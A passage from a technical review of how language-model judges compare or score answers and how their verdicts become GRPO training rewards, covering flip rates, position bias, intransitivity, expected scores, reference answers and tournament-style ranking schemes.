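The measurement uses only one example query, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does. Zhang and colleagues also repeated only the scores, not the pairwise verdicts. To support the claim that verdicts are more stable, they cite earlier work in decision theory.

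*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated both pairwise comparisons and pointwise scores with the same judges. The 29 questions covered ten categories, and each had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

For each pair, Yagubyan calculated a flip rate, the share of trials that departed from the majority verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini (95% interval 7.7 to 19.4) and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini (7.7 to 20.3). The averages conceal a sharp divide. The medians were only 4% and 6%, and about three in ten questions never produced a flip, but 28% of questions had flip rates above 20% and one reached 56%. (Rates above 50% are possible because the judge could also call a tie.)

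Based on Yagubyan's figures for stable and unstable questions, running the judge again would change roughly one verdict in five. Yagubyan's own estimate is about one in seven, but it relies on the flip rate, which compares a single trial with the majority of 50. Two single trials disagree more often because either one can depart from the majority.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge always writes its most probable next word, cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them it flipped half the time. Yagubyan suspects that small numerical variations in the provider's systems caused this. If the order of the answers was still random in this test, position bias could also explain the flips, since a judge that always chose the first answer would flip about half the time even if it had no randomness of its own.

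Majority voting is less effective on pairs whose verdicts flip often. On average, three trials were enough to match the 50-trial verdict 90% of the time, but the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10% required 15 trials. Voting also doesn't remove differences between judges or between prompts. The two judges' majority verdicts disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions, and rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

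### Winners without a gap in scores

When the same judges scored the answers, they gave both answers in a pair similar scores. The average gap between the mean scores for a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.60. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice exaggerates differences that are weak or nonexistent.

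His data also allow a reading more favourable to comparison. His significance tests found no difference between the two models' scores across all 29 questions, but they don't test whether the two answers to any one question differ. Averaging 50 scores per answer reduces the error in the gap between each pair of answers to about 0.12 points. If no pair differed in quality, the average gap would be about 0.10, so gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 suggest that the scores did reflect small differences in quality, which are too small to show in a single score.

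The same figures allow a rough comparison of repeatability. Subtracting one score from another gives a difference with a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. That difference would point the same way as the long-run average in at most about 59% of trials for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4.1-mini. A single pairwise verdict matched its own long-run majority about 86% of the time. (The estimate uses one noise level for both judges and ignores rounding to whole scores.)

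On close pairs, these judges repeated their verdicts much more reliably than their score differences. The study has no human labels for these pairs, so it can't show whether the verdicts were right.

### Conflicts and cycles

A judge can also contradict itself across formats or across pairs. Testing for these contradictions does not require human labels either, which some researchers consider an advantage. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human-annotated benchmarks introduce the annotators' biases.

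*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of contradiction on answers to 580 questions from two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The judges scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the comparison counted as a tie.

A conflict occurs when the judge's scores for two answers disagree with its verdict when comparing them. The definition is strict. If both answers score 4 and the judge prefers one of them in a comparison, that counts as a conflict, although the difference may only be too small to show on a five-point scale. To measure intransitivity, the researchers took sets of four or five answers and counted a set as inconsistent if the judge's preferences among any three of them were intransitive. This includes cycles and also inconsistent ties, such as tying A with B and B with C but preferring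 A to C.

| Judge | Conflicts between scores and verdicts | Inconsistent sets of four | Inconsistent sets of five | Sets of five, after combining probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The rates for sets look high partly because a set of five contains ten triples, and a violation in any one of them counts against the whole set. If the triples were independent, GPT-4o's figures would imply a violation in about 3% of triples, and Llama-3.1-70B's in just under 2%. Eight rollouts contain 56 triples, so a round-robin among them would typically contain one or two violations. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most violations involve ties, so genuine cycles are even rarer for the better judges.

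More capable judges were not always more consistent. GPT-4o did worse than Llama-3.1-70B on every measure in the table, and Gemma-2-9B was more consistent than Gemma-2-27B. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the original. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics may have damaged the model's ability to judge.

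The last column of the table shows the effect of a different rule for combining the two orders. The researchers add up the probabilities the judge gave to each verdict and choose the most probable, instead of recording a tie when the orders disagree. For GPT-4o, inconsistent sets of five fell from 24.3% to 6.0%, but agreement with the reference labels rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose by 1.2 points. Even breaking ties at random would have raised agreement somewhat, because this measure counts a wrongly declared tie as an error. Much of the inconsistency came from the way the researchers recorded uncertain verdicts.

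Cycles may still help identify which judges to trust. Qian and colleagues' method, BT-σ, fits a single ranking to comparisons from several judges. It adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it without human labels, so that a judge whose comparisons fit the common ranking poorly has less influence. The estimated reliabilities correlated strongly with separate measures of how rarely each judge's preferences formed cycles. BT-σ also produced better rankings than simple averaging on benchmarks of generated text.

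Producing few cycles is a useful sign that a judge is reliable, but it doesn't prove it. A judge that ranks answers by length never produces a cycle, and if every judge on a panel shares that bias, the common ranking will reflect it. A judge that weighs several criteria can also produce a cycle without making a mistake, as in the earlier example of the three letters.

### Position bias and what swapping removes

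The size of position bias is less certain than is often assumed. Yagubyan reports that with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions (72%), significantly more than chance. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 (59%), which is compatible with chance.

The 72% figure is hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" both for the answer in first place and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and it does not isolate position bias under either reading. If A means first place, even a consistent judge would have flipped on about half of the trials, since the order was random, but the flip rates on most questions were too low for that. If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the result may reflect the model's preference for its own writing, which Yagubyan raises as a possible explanation.

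Yu measured the effect of order on rankings more directly, by asking for each ranking twice with the descriptions in a different order. Consistency between the two rankings was 0.87 for Flash and 0.74 for Flash-Lite, so order affected both judges, but it affected Flash, the stronger one, less.

Averaging a judge's estimates from both orders removes a constant preference for one position. Suppose a judge would give answer A a 0.6 probability of being better on the merits, but adds 0.2 for whichever answer comes first. With A first, it gives A a probability of 0.8. With B first, it gives B 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A. Qian and colleagues average the two estimates for A, which gives (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6, the same as on the merits.

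With only verdicts, without probabilities, the same judge picks A in one order and B in the other, so the result is a tie and the mild preference for A is lost. This explains why combining probabilities reduced inconsistency so sharply in *TrustJudge*. Zhang and colleagues keep some of this information by having their pairwise judge score each rollout in both orders, then adding that rollout's two scores.

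Swapping cannot remove a bias that acts differently in the two orders, such as when the judge favours the first answer only if it is long. It also does not remove random variation or any bias towards a feature of the answer itself. The judges in *TrustJudge* saw every pair in both orders, so its rates of intransitivity show how much inconsistency remains after swapping.

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes less compute. Yu notes that a preference for one position then favours no rollout on average and only adds noise to the rewards. But with a handful of comparisons per rollout, that noise may not average out.

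### Whether verdict probabilities are calibrated

None of these measurements shows whether a judge's confidence is justified. A direct test would compare the judge's probabilities with how often people agreed with its verdicts. Yu and Yagubyan recorded verdicts without probabilities, so their results cannot be used for this comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues use the probabilities to choose between verdicts, but they measure accuracy only by whether the final verdict is correct.

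Qian and colleagues come closest, by testing whether a judge's probabilities are consistent with one another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge that gives A a 70% chance of being better than B, and B a 70% chance of being better than C, should give A about an 84% chance against C. If it gives 60% instead, no set of quality scores can reproduce all three numbers. They found that such inconsistencies occur in practice and make the probabilities less useful for ranking. In some cases, a ranking based only on which answer won was better than one that also used the judge's confidence.

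Consistency of this kind does not guarantee calibration either. If a judge doubled all its log-odds, 60% would become 69% and 80% would become 94%. The new probabilities would still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and give the same ranking, but the old and new probabilities could not both be calibrated.

Using these probabilities as rewards means that such overconfidence alters the relative sizes of the advantages. In this example, the stronger answer's probability exceeds 0.5 by three times as much as the weaker one's before the probabilities change (0.30 against 0.10) and by 2.3 times as much afterwards (0.44 against 0.19). GRPO's normalization cannot undo a change in these proportions. The distortion is still mild compared with a reversed verdict, and the accuracy of the verdicts matters more than their calibration when choosing between scores and comparisons.

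## How far pointwise scoring can be improved

About half of the gap Yu measured for the stronger of his two judges came from tied scores. Two answers can tie because the judge finds them equally good, or because a program records only one whole number per answer and discards everything else the judge computed. In the second case, developers can recover some of the loss without asking the judge to compare answers.

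### Expected scores

The expected score, the probability-weighted average described earlier, can separate answers whose printed scores tie. For example, a judge using a scale from 1 to 9 might print 8 for two answers because 8 is the most probable score for each.

| Answer | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.25 |
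| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.50 |

With printed scores, GRPO would treat A and B alike. A's expected score is 0.75 points higher than B's, and scoring each answer still takes only one judge call.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the two readings on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, and on the MT-Bench pairs where all human raters agreed. It counts ties as half right. The table gives the accuracy of scores produced without written reasoning, next to the best of eight pairwise results for the same judge.

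| Judge | RewardBench: printed | Expected | Best pairwise | MT-Bench: printed | Expected | Best pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 71.9% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

Expected scores beat printed scores throughout. For the three small judges, they also beat every pairwise result on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench only one of them, Prometheus, did better by scoring than by comparing. GPT-4o still did better by comparing. Without reasoning, its printed scores trailed its printed verdicts by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 5.1 on MT-Bench. Expected scores cut those gaps to 1.7 and 2.4, so reading only the printed score accounted for about 70% of the gap on RewardBench and about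 half on MT-Bench.

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores ordered 72% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This improvement over chance accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points Llama gained.

Asking for a finer scale is a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, presumably because the judge kept using the same few numbers. But Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%.

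Expected scores also follow the strength of human preferences more closely. On the full MT-Bench set, the researchers turned each pair of score distributions into a predicted preference between 0 and 1 and compared it with the average human judgment. For GPT-4o, the mean squared error was 0.145 with printed scores and 0.097 with expected scores. (This measure mixes calibration with accuracy, so better calibration need not explain the whole drop.)

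Many judges write an assessment before they score, which removes much of the information that the expected score uses. Suppose a judge's assessments of an essay mention a factual error about half the time and otherwise praise the essay. The judge then prints a score with near certainty, 6 if it has mentioned the error and 8 if it hasn't. Without a written assessment, it might have split its probability between 6 and 8, giving an expected score of 7. After writing one, its expected score is close to either 6 or 8, depending on which assessment it happened to write.

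Once a judge reasons, most of its uncertainty shows up as differences between one assessment and the next, so recovering it takes several assessments of the same answer. The measurements fit this account. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The accuracy of Llama's expected scores fell from 79.3% without reasoning to 72.7% with it, while the accuracy of its printed scores fell less, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

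### Averaging repeated scores

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairwise and pointwise judges that reason before judging. They trained both kinds from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. The pointwise judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1, and receives a reward if it scores the preferred answer higher.

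Both were tested on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human preferences between chatbot answers with pairs of answers from tasks where a program can check correctness.

| Judge size | One score | Mean of 32 scores | One verdict | Combined verdict from 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 54.5% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | 57.8% | 70.0% | 69.6% | 70.4% |

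The mean of 32 scores was slightly more accurate than one verdict and slightly less accurate than 32 verdicts combined. But the jump from 57.8% to 70.0% overstates the benefit of averaging for training, because Whitehouse and colleagues appear to count tied scores as errors. On the correctness half of PPE, the 70B judge's single scores were right on 65.0% of pairs and tied on 13.7%. Giving ties half credit raises its accuracy to about 71.9%, compared with 74.8% for the mean of 32. On the same basis, averaging would raise the 8B judge's accuracy from 58.5% to 60.7%. Averaging therefore adds two or three points on these pairs.

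The same correction nearly closes the gap between the formats. If a pair also counts as half right when the pairwise judge picks a different response after their order is swapped, the best pairwise judges score about 72.2% and 58.3% on the correctness pairs, compared with 71.9% and 58.5% for the best pointwise judges. Both formats use the same base models and training pairs, so this is good evidence that the format matters little for judging correctness.

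Pairwise judging kept a small lead in predicting human preferences, which are closer to non-verifiable tasks. With 32 samples per judgment, the 70B pairwise judge agreed with people on 67.0% of pairs and the pointwise judge on 65.1%. Scoring each answer 32 times also takes 256 calls for eight rollouts, while comparing every pair once in each order takes 56.

### Adding a reference answer

A developer can add an example of a good answer to a pointwise judge's prompt, which normally has none. The judge still scores a single rollout, but it can now measure that rollout against the example, which brings the task closer to a comparison.

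*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* applies this to the 1-to-5 ratings described earlier, using five sets of human-labelled pairs. References raised the average accuracy of 11 open-weight judges from 67.8% to 73.6%. The average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose less, from 80.0% to 81.7%.

References helped pairwise judging at least as much. The same 11 judges' accuracy at comparing answers rose from 72.3% to 79.1%, which widened pairwise judging's lead over pointwise scoring from 4.5 points to 5.5. A pointwise judge with a reference was about as accurate as a pairwise judge without one. Some of the pairwise gain came from better instructions, since rewriting the prompt without adding a reference raised accuracy to 73.7%. The same may be true of the pointwise gain. A five-point scale also produces many ties, which probably puts pointwise scoring at a disadvantage in this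 comparison.

One of the five sets, LLMBar-Adversarial, pairs a correct answer with one that departs from the instructions but is superficially more appealing. Without references, pointwise scoring did better on this set than pairwise comparison, at 65.0% against 61.7%. With references, pairwise comparison did better, at 74.9% against 71.7%.

The quality of the reference matters too. In a pairwise test over four of the sets, references from GPT-4o raised Llama-3.1-70B from 83.2% to 85.6%, while references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, raised it only to 83.4%. For creative writing, even a good reference may be a poor guide, because two good poems can have almost nothing in common. The pairwise prompt includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and a policy trained on such a reward could learn to avoid invention.

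### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

A Bradley-Terry scorer returns only a number, whereas newer methods use pairs of responses to train a judge that writes an assessment and then a score.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, have the judge score the preferred answer several times and the rejected answer several times, never showing it both at once. Each scoring earns +1 or −1:

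- A scoring of the preferred answer earns +1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's mean score by more than a margin.
- A scoring of the rejected answer earns +1 if it falls below the preferred answer's mean score by more than the margin.

The margin is zero for pairs that people labelled "better" and one point for those labelled "much better". Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 4, with a mean of 6.5, and the rejected answer gets 6, 6, 5 and 7, with a mean of 6. With a margin of zero, the preferred answer's 4 and the rejected answer's 7 earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1. GRPO then makes the assessments that led to the 4 and the 7 less likely.

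Training collapsed when Song and colleagues tried a reward closer to Bradley-Terry, which gives each scoring the average probability σ(lead) of beating the other answer's scores. To see why, suppose that four scorings put the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one by 2, 3, 3 and 4 points. All four scorings rank the answers correctly, and their rewards are 0.88, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.98. GRPO divides by the small spread of these rewards, which gives advantages of −1.64, 0.28, 0.28 and 1.07, so the judge learns to exaggerate the lead. Under the threshold rule with a margin of zero, all four rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero.

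Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found the same problem with a judge of generated and edited images. Under the Bradley-Terry-style reward, scores for preferred images kept rising towards the top of the scale, and scores for the others kept falling towards the bottom. They too address this with a threshold relative to the other group's mean. Before scoring, their judge writes criteria for the particular request and image, then answers yes or no on each. It learned this procedure from about 48,000 annotated cases before training on about 4,000 pairs.

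Song and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter judges trained from the same base model on the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge notices small changes in content and ignores style, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| IRPM, pointwise with reasoning | 79.6% | 74.6% |
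| Pairwise with reasoning | 84.3% | 71.1% |

On RM-Bench, the IRPM judge scored about halfway between the Bradley-Terry scorer and the higher-scoring pairwise judge. It beat the pairwise judge on JudgeBench by about 12 pairs, which is too few to be strong evidence that it is better.

Averaging eight scores improved the trained judge's accuracy more than training had. Across four benchmarks, training raised the base model's accuracy from 73.8% to 77.2%. Averaging two scores raised it to 79.6%, and averaging eight raised it to 81.4%. Ties explain less of the gain here than in *J1*, because Song and colleagues gave ties half credit even before averaging. Averaging eight scores reduced ties from 8.2% of pairs to 0.5%. If 70% of the broken ties were decided correctly, that would account for about 1.5 points of the 4.2-point gain. Most of the rest presumably came from less noise in the scores.

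Reasoning also helped. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge from Song and colleagues averaged 74.0% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench when trained to reason before scoring, but 71.6% when trained to print only a score. Wang and colleagues' small judges usually performed better without reasoning, but they had not been trained to reason towards a score.

Some pairwise judges also score each answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three 8B pairwise judges, one that returned a verdict, one that returned two scores, and one that returned both. Their accuracy on the correctness half of PPE was almost identical, at 59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3%. The pairwise scores had wider gaps between good and bad answers than the pointwise judge's scores did. But pairwise scores are relative, so the same answer may get an 8 beside a weak rival and a 6 beside a strong one.

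### Which remedies reached policy training

Benchmark pairs often come from different models, whereas a judge in GRPO must distinguish between rollouts from a single policy. A gain on a benchmark may therefore be smaller in training, or larger if close pairs produce more ties.

Wang and colleagues tested expected scores only on benchmarks, but Liu, Yu and colleagues used them as a training reward. *J1* also reports results for repeated scores only on benchmarks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes policy training, but with the pairwise judge. That judge compared all pairs among five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst answers became training data for Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs without computing GRPO advantages.

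The comparison-trained judges worked as rewards. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several judges and measured its accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one IRPM score per answer, more than with the pairwise judge RRM or a Bradley-Terry scorer. With the mean of four scores, the policy reached 56.6% and overtook one trained with another pairwise judge, RM-R1, on the same computing budget.

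The result is encouraging for pointwise judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the judges were trained on different data. The training questions also had known answers, and the examination measures correctness, so the result provides little evidence about whether an IRPM score would improve stories or letters of condolence.

Bai and colleagues report that their pointwise judge, trained partly on comparisons, improved several image generators when it supplied the reward. Their result shows that such a judge can work on image generation, which is closer to a non-verifiable task.

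### What only absolute scores supply

Pointwise scores can be useful even when they rank answers no better than pairwise comparisons do. Their simplest use is to show that a whole group of answers is bad. If four rollouts score 3, 2, 2 and 1, a developer can see that the policy has failed on the prompt. A round-robin of pairwise comparisons would not show this, because the average win rate is the same for four bad answers as for four excellent ones.

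GRPO also discards the absolute level of the scores when it subtracts the group's mean, so training reinforces the best of four bad answers as strongly as the best of four good ones if the gaps between scores are the same. A developer who wants to use the absolute level has to do so before the normalization, for example by dropping groups whose best score is below 4.

A developer might set a pass mark, rewarding only answers that score at least 7 or rejecting any answer that a safety rubric scores below 1. A pass mark requires scores that are calibrated across prompts, which training on comparisons does not ensure. The rewards in *J1* and *IRPM*, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Song and colleagues describe their scores as consistent for ranking answers to a fixed prompt. A pass mark is better justified for the image judge, because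 it first learned from scores that experts had calibrated.

Comparison can partly substitute for an absolute scale if the developer has an answer of known quality for each prompt. The judge can pass any response at least as good as an acceptable reference answer, but this fixes only one point on the scale.

Absolute scores also help when a developer combines the judge's reward with other rewards. Suppose a report loses 0.2 for omitting a required citation. Report A omits it but is otherwise slightly better than report B, and a pointwise judge scores them 0.71 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the penalty, A has 0.51 and B has 0.70, so training favours B. If a pairwise judge picks A and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, A has 0.8 after the penalty and B has 0, so training favours A. The pairwise reward turns a 0.01 difference in quality into a difference of 1, which is more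 than the 0.2 penalty can offset.

Using the verdict's probability would reduce this problem, because a judge that gives A a 51% chance of being better would leave A with 0.31 and B with 0.49. A pointwise judge can have the same problem if the developer normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The 0.01 lead then becomes as large as any other lead between two rollouts, so the judge's scale no longer limits how much a small difference in quality can outweigh.

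## How comparisons become rewards for a group

Before GRPO can use a pairwise judge's verdicts, developers have to decide which rollouts the judge compares and how to turn the verdicts into numbers. Both choices affect what the policy learns, even when every verdict is right.

### Round-robin win rates

The simplest scheme has the judge compare every pair. Wang, Li and colleagues use it in Pref-GRPO to train image generators. The policy generates G images for a prompt, and the judge sees the prompt with two images at a time and picks the better one. The reward for image i is its win rate,

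wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1),

and GRPO turns the win rates into advantages with its usual formula.

Suppose a pointwise judge scores four rollouts, A, B, C and D, at 8, 8, 8 and 7. The mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.58 and D gets −1.73. A pairwise judge may find differences that these scores don't show. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and its other choices are consistent with that order, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training on the win rates therefore makes C less likely, although training on the scores would have made it more likely.

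Win rates can also produce the same advantages as the scores if the judge may call a tie and each tied rollout gets half a win. When A, B and C tie with one another and all beat D, their win rates are 0.67 each and D's is 0. The advantages are again 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D.

Win rates also limit how much GRPO can enlarge tiny gaps between scores, the problem described earlier that Wang, Li and colleagues call an illusory advantage. They argue that clipping the advantages would make the updates smaller, but the policy would still follow the judge's errors. With four rollouts and no ties, the standard deviation of the win rates is at least 0.17, so when GRPO divides by it, the differences grow by a factor of six at most. But one wrong verdict between two nearly identical images still takes a third of a point from one image's win rate and adds it to the other's.

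### Majority votes and cycles

The round-robin in *RRC*, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues call self-competitive ranking, gives each rollout a reward of α times its number of wins, with α = 0.1. GRPO's normalization cancels α unless the developer adds another reward. In some runs, a correctly formatted answer also earns 1 point. In a group of eight, a rollout that wins all seven comparisons earns 0.7 for them, so if its format is wrong, it scores below a correctly formatted rollout that loses all seven. With α = 1, it would score 7 to the other's 1. Results were stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined gradually above 1. The researchers attribute the decline to unstable normalization, but if those runs included the format reward, its smaller relative weight is a more likely cause.

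A judge that reasons may change its verdict from one query to the next, so *RRC* can also query the judge several times about each pair, with the two answers in random order, and take the majority verdict. Majority verdicts can still form a cycle. Suppose each pair gets eight votes, and A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each rollout has one win, so all three rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

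*RRC* repairs such cycles with the Kemeny rule, which selects the order that agrees with the most votes. The order A, B, C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes, while the next best, C, A, B, agrees with 14. To avoid checking every order, the algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. It takes the pair with the largest lead in votes, here A and B, and fixes A above B.
2. It moves to the next largest lead and fixes B above C.
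3. It adds whatever follows from the pairs already fixed, here A above C, and ignores any verdict that would close a cycle, here C's win over A.

The shortcut finds the best order in this example but may miss it in others. Eight rollouts have only 40,320 possible orders, so a program could check them all.

After the repair, each rollout's reward is α times the number of rollouts ranked below it, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Overriding the weakest verdict has turned a three-way tie into a complete ranking. Counting votes instead of majorities would be more cautious. A has 10 of its 16 votes, while B and C have 7 each, which gives advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The votes support putting A first but don't clearly separate B from C. If the cycle arose because the judge weighed several criteria, as in the earlier example of the three letters, it may not be an error.

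### Comparison with an anchor

Comparing every rollout with one anchor takes far fewer judgments than a round-robin. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for creative writing this way. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, picks one rollout from the group at random as the anchor and has a pairwise judge compare it with the others. The judge first writes criteria suited to the request and the two texts, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each text. A rollout that outscores the anchor in every vote gets +1, and any other gets −1. The algorithm uses these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

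This reward does not depend on the size of the lead. The lead is also a poor measure of how much better one text is, because during training the judge receives only part of its accuracy reward when it picks the right text by less than 2 points. It therefore learns to give leads of at least 2 points even for close pairs.

If the judge always ranks the four rollouts A, B, C, D, the advantages depend on which one becomes the anchor. (Applied literally, the formula gives the anchor −1, because it can't beat itself.)

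| Anchor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The average rewards are evenly spaced, like the win rates in a round-robin, so over many prompts the random anchor approximates a round-robin with fewer comparisons. In a single update, however, the anchor only splits the group in two, at a random point.

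Jia and colleagues argue that the algorithm needs no normalization because the expected advantage is zero. That holds if the anchor is left out and every comparison has a clear winner. The average advantage in the table is −0.25. Requiring a rollout to win every vote lowers the average further. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks at random in each of two votes, a rollout gets +1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.5. A negative average makes the sampled answers less likely as a group, whatever their quality. The algorithm also includes dynamic sampling, which discards uninformative groups and may limit this effect.

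In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues use a different anchor, the rollout the policy produces when it always chooses its most probable next word. They sample the other N − 1 rollouts with more randomness so that the group covers different approaches. The judge compares each of these rollouts with the anchor, reading both in full, including the reasoning and tool calls, and gives each a score. The ranking uses each rollout's score and the anchor's average score across its comparisons.

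Zhang and colleagues note that this scheme captures how far a rollout beats the anchor but loses small differences between rollouts. Thurstone's model shows how much can be lost when the judge gives only verdicts. Suppose the anchor has quality 0, two rollouts have qualities 2 and 3, and the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1. The rollouts beat the anchor 97.7% and 99.9% of the time, so in almost 98% of cases both win and get the same reward. Comparing each rollout with the anchor puts the better one ahead in only 2.3% of cases, while comparing them directly would do so in 84%.

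Scores such as those in *ArenaRL* can separate two rollouts that both beat the anchor, but each score comes from a separate query. If one rollout scores 8 when compared with the anchor and another scores 7, the judge has not compared the two directly. This is close to pointwise scoring with a reference answer in the prompt, which has the same weakness on small differences.

*RRC* instead compares each rollout with several anchors, eight in the main experiments, and bases its reward on how many it beats. Two good rollouts get different rewards if some anchors fall between them in quality. Wang, Zhu and colleagues generate the anchors in advance with a fixed reference policy. They argue that anchors drawn from the current policy would improve along with it, so the same answer would earn less reward as training went on.

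The argument is only partly convincing for GRPO. If better anchors reduce every rollout's wins by the same number, the reduction cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The paper's proof also relies on an extra gradient term for how the reward changes with the policy, which GRPO omits because it treats rewards as fixed numbers. Fixed anchors also have a drawback. Once the policy is clearly better than they are, every rollout beats all eight and gets the same reward, so training on that prompt stops until a developer replaces the anchors with better ones.

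### Knockout and Swiss tournaments

A tournament compares rollouts with one another without comparing every pair. Zhang and colleagues use seeded single elimination in their main experiments. The anchor comparisons first give a provisional ranking, or seeding. The knockout then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. In each match, the judge scores both rollouts in both orders, and the one with the higher total advances.

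The seeding keeps good rollouts apart in the early rounds. In a random draw of eight, the two best meet in the first round with probability 1/7, and the second-best is then eliminated and can finish no higher than fifth. Seeding reduces this risk if the anchor comparisons place the strongest rollouts near the top, but these comparisons are poor at distinguishing rollouts that both beat the anchor easily.

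The final ranking depends on how far each rollout advances. Average scores from earlier matches break ties between rollouts that lose in the same round. This tiebreak is less reliable than a direct comparison because the judge scored the tied rollouts beside different opponents, and a rollout may look worse beside a strong opponent.

The other two formats start without seeding:

- In double elimination, a rollout goes out only after two losses, so one unlucky verdict cannot remove it.
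- In a Swiss system, every rollout plays in each of about log₂ N rounds, against an opponent with the same record. Total wins decide the ranking, and ties go to the rollout whose opponents won more matches (the Buchholz score).

With four rollouts, a Swiss system takes two rounds. Suppose A beats D and B beats C in the first round. A then meets B, and C meets D. If A and C win, B and C have one win each, and their opponents' wins break the tie. B's opponents won three matches and C's won one, so B finishes second. This tiebreak fails if A beats B and C beats D in the first round, then A beats C and B beats D in the second. B and C have each lost to A and beaten D, so their opponents have the same number of wins, and the judge has never compared B with C.

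Whichever format they use, Zhang and colleagues convert the final ranking into rewards with

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where the best rollout has rank 0. Four rollouts get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, exactly the win rates of a round-robin without ties or cycles, so their advantages are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With eight rollouts, the advantages run from 1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps of 0.44. Every group gets the same set of advantages, and the tournament decides only which rollout receives which.

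### Repeated tournaments

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, award points for wins instead of converting a final ranking. They train a policy to write research reports, with eight rollouts per question and a rubric for each question. The tournament works as follows:

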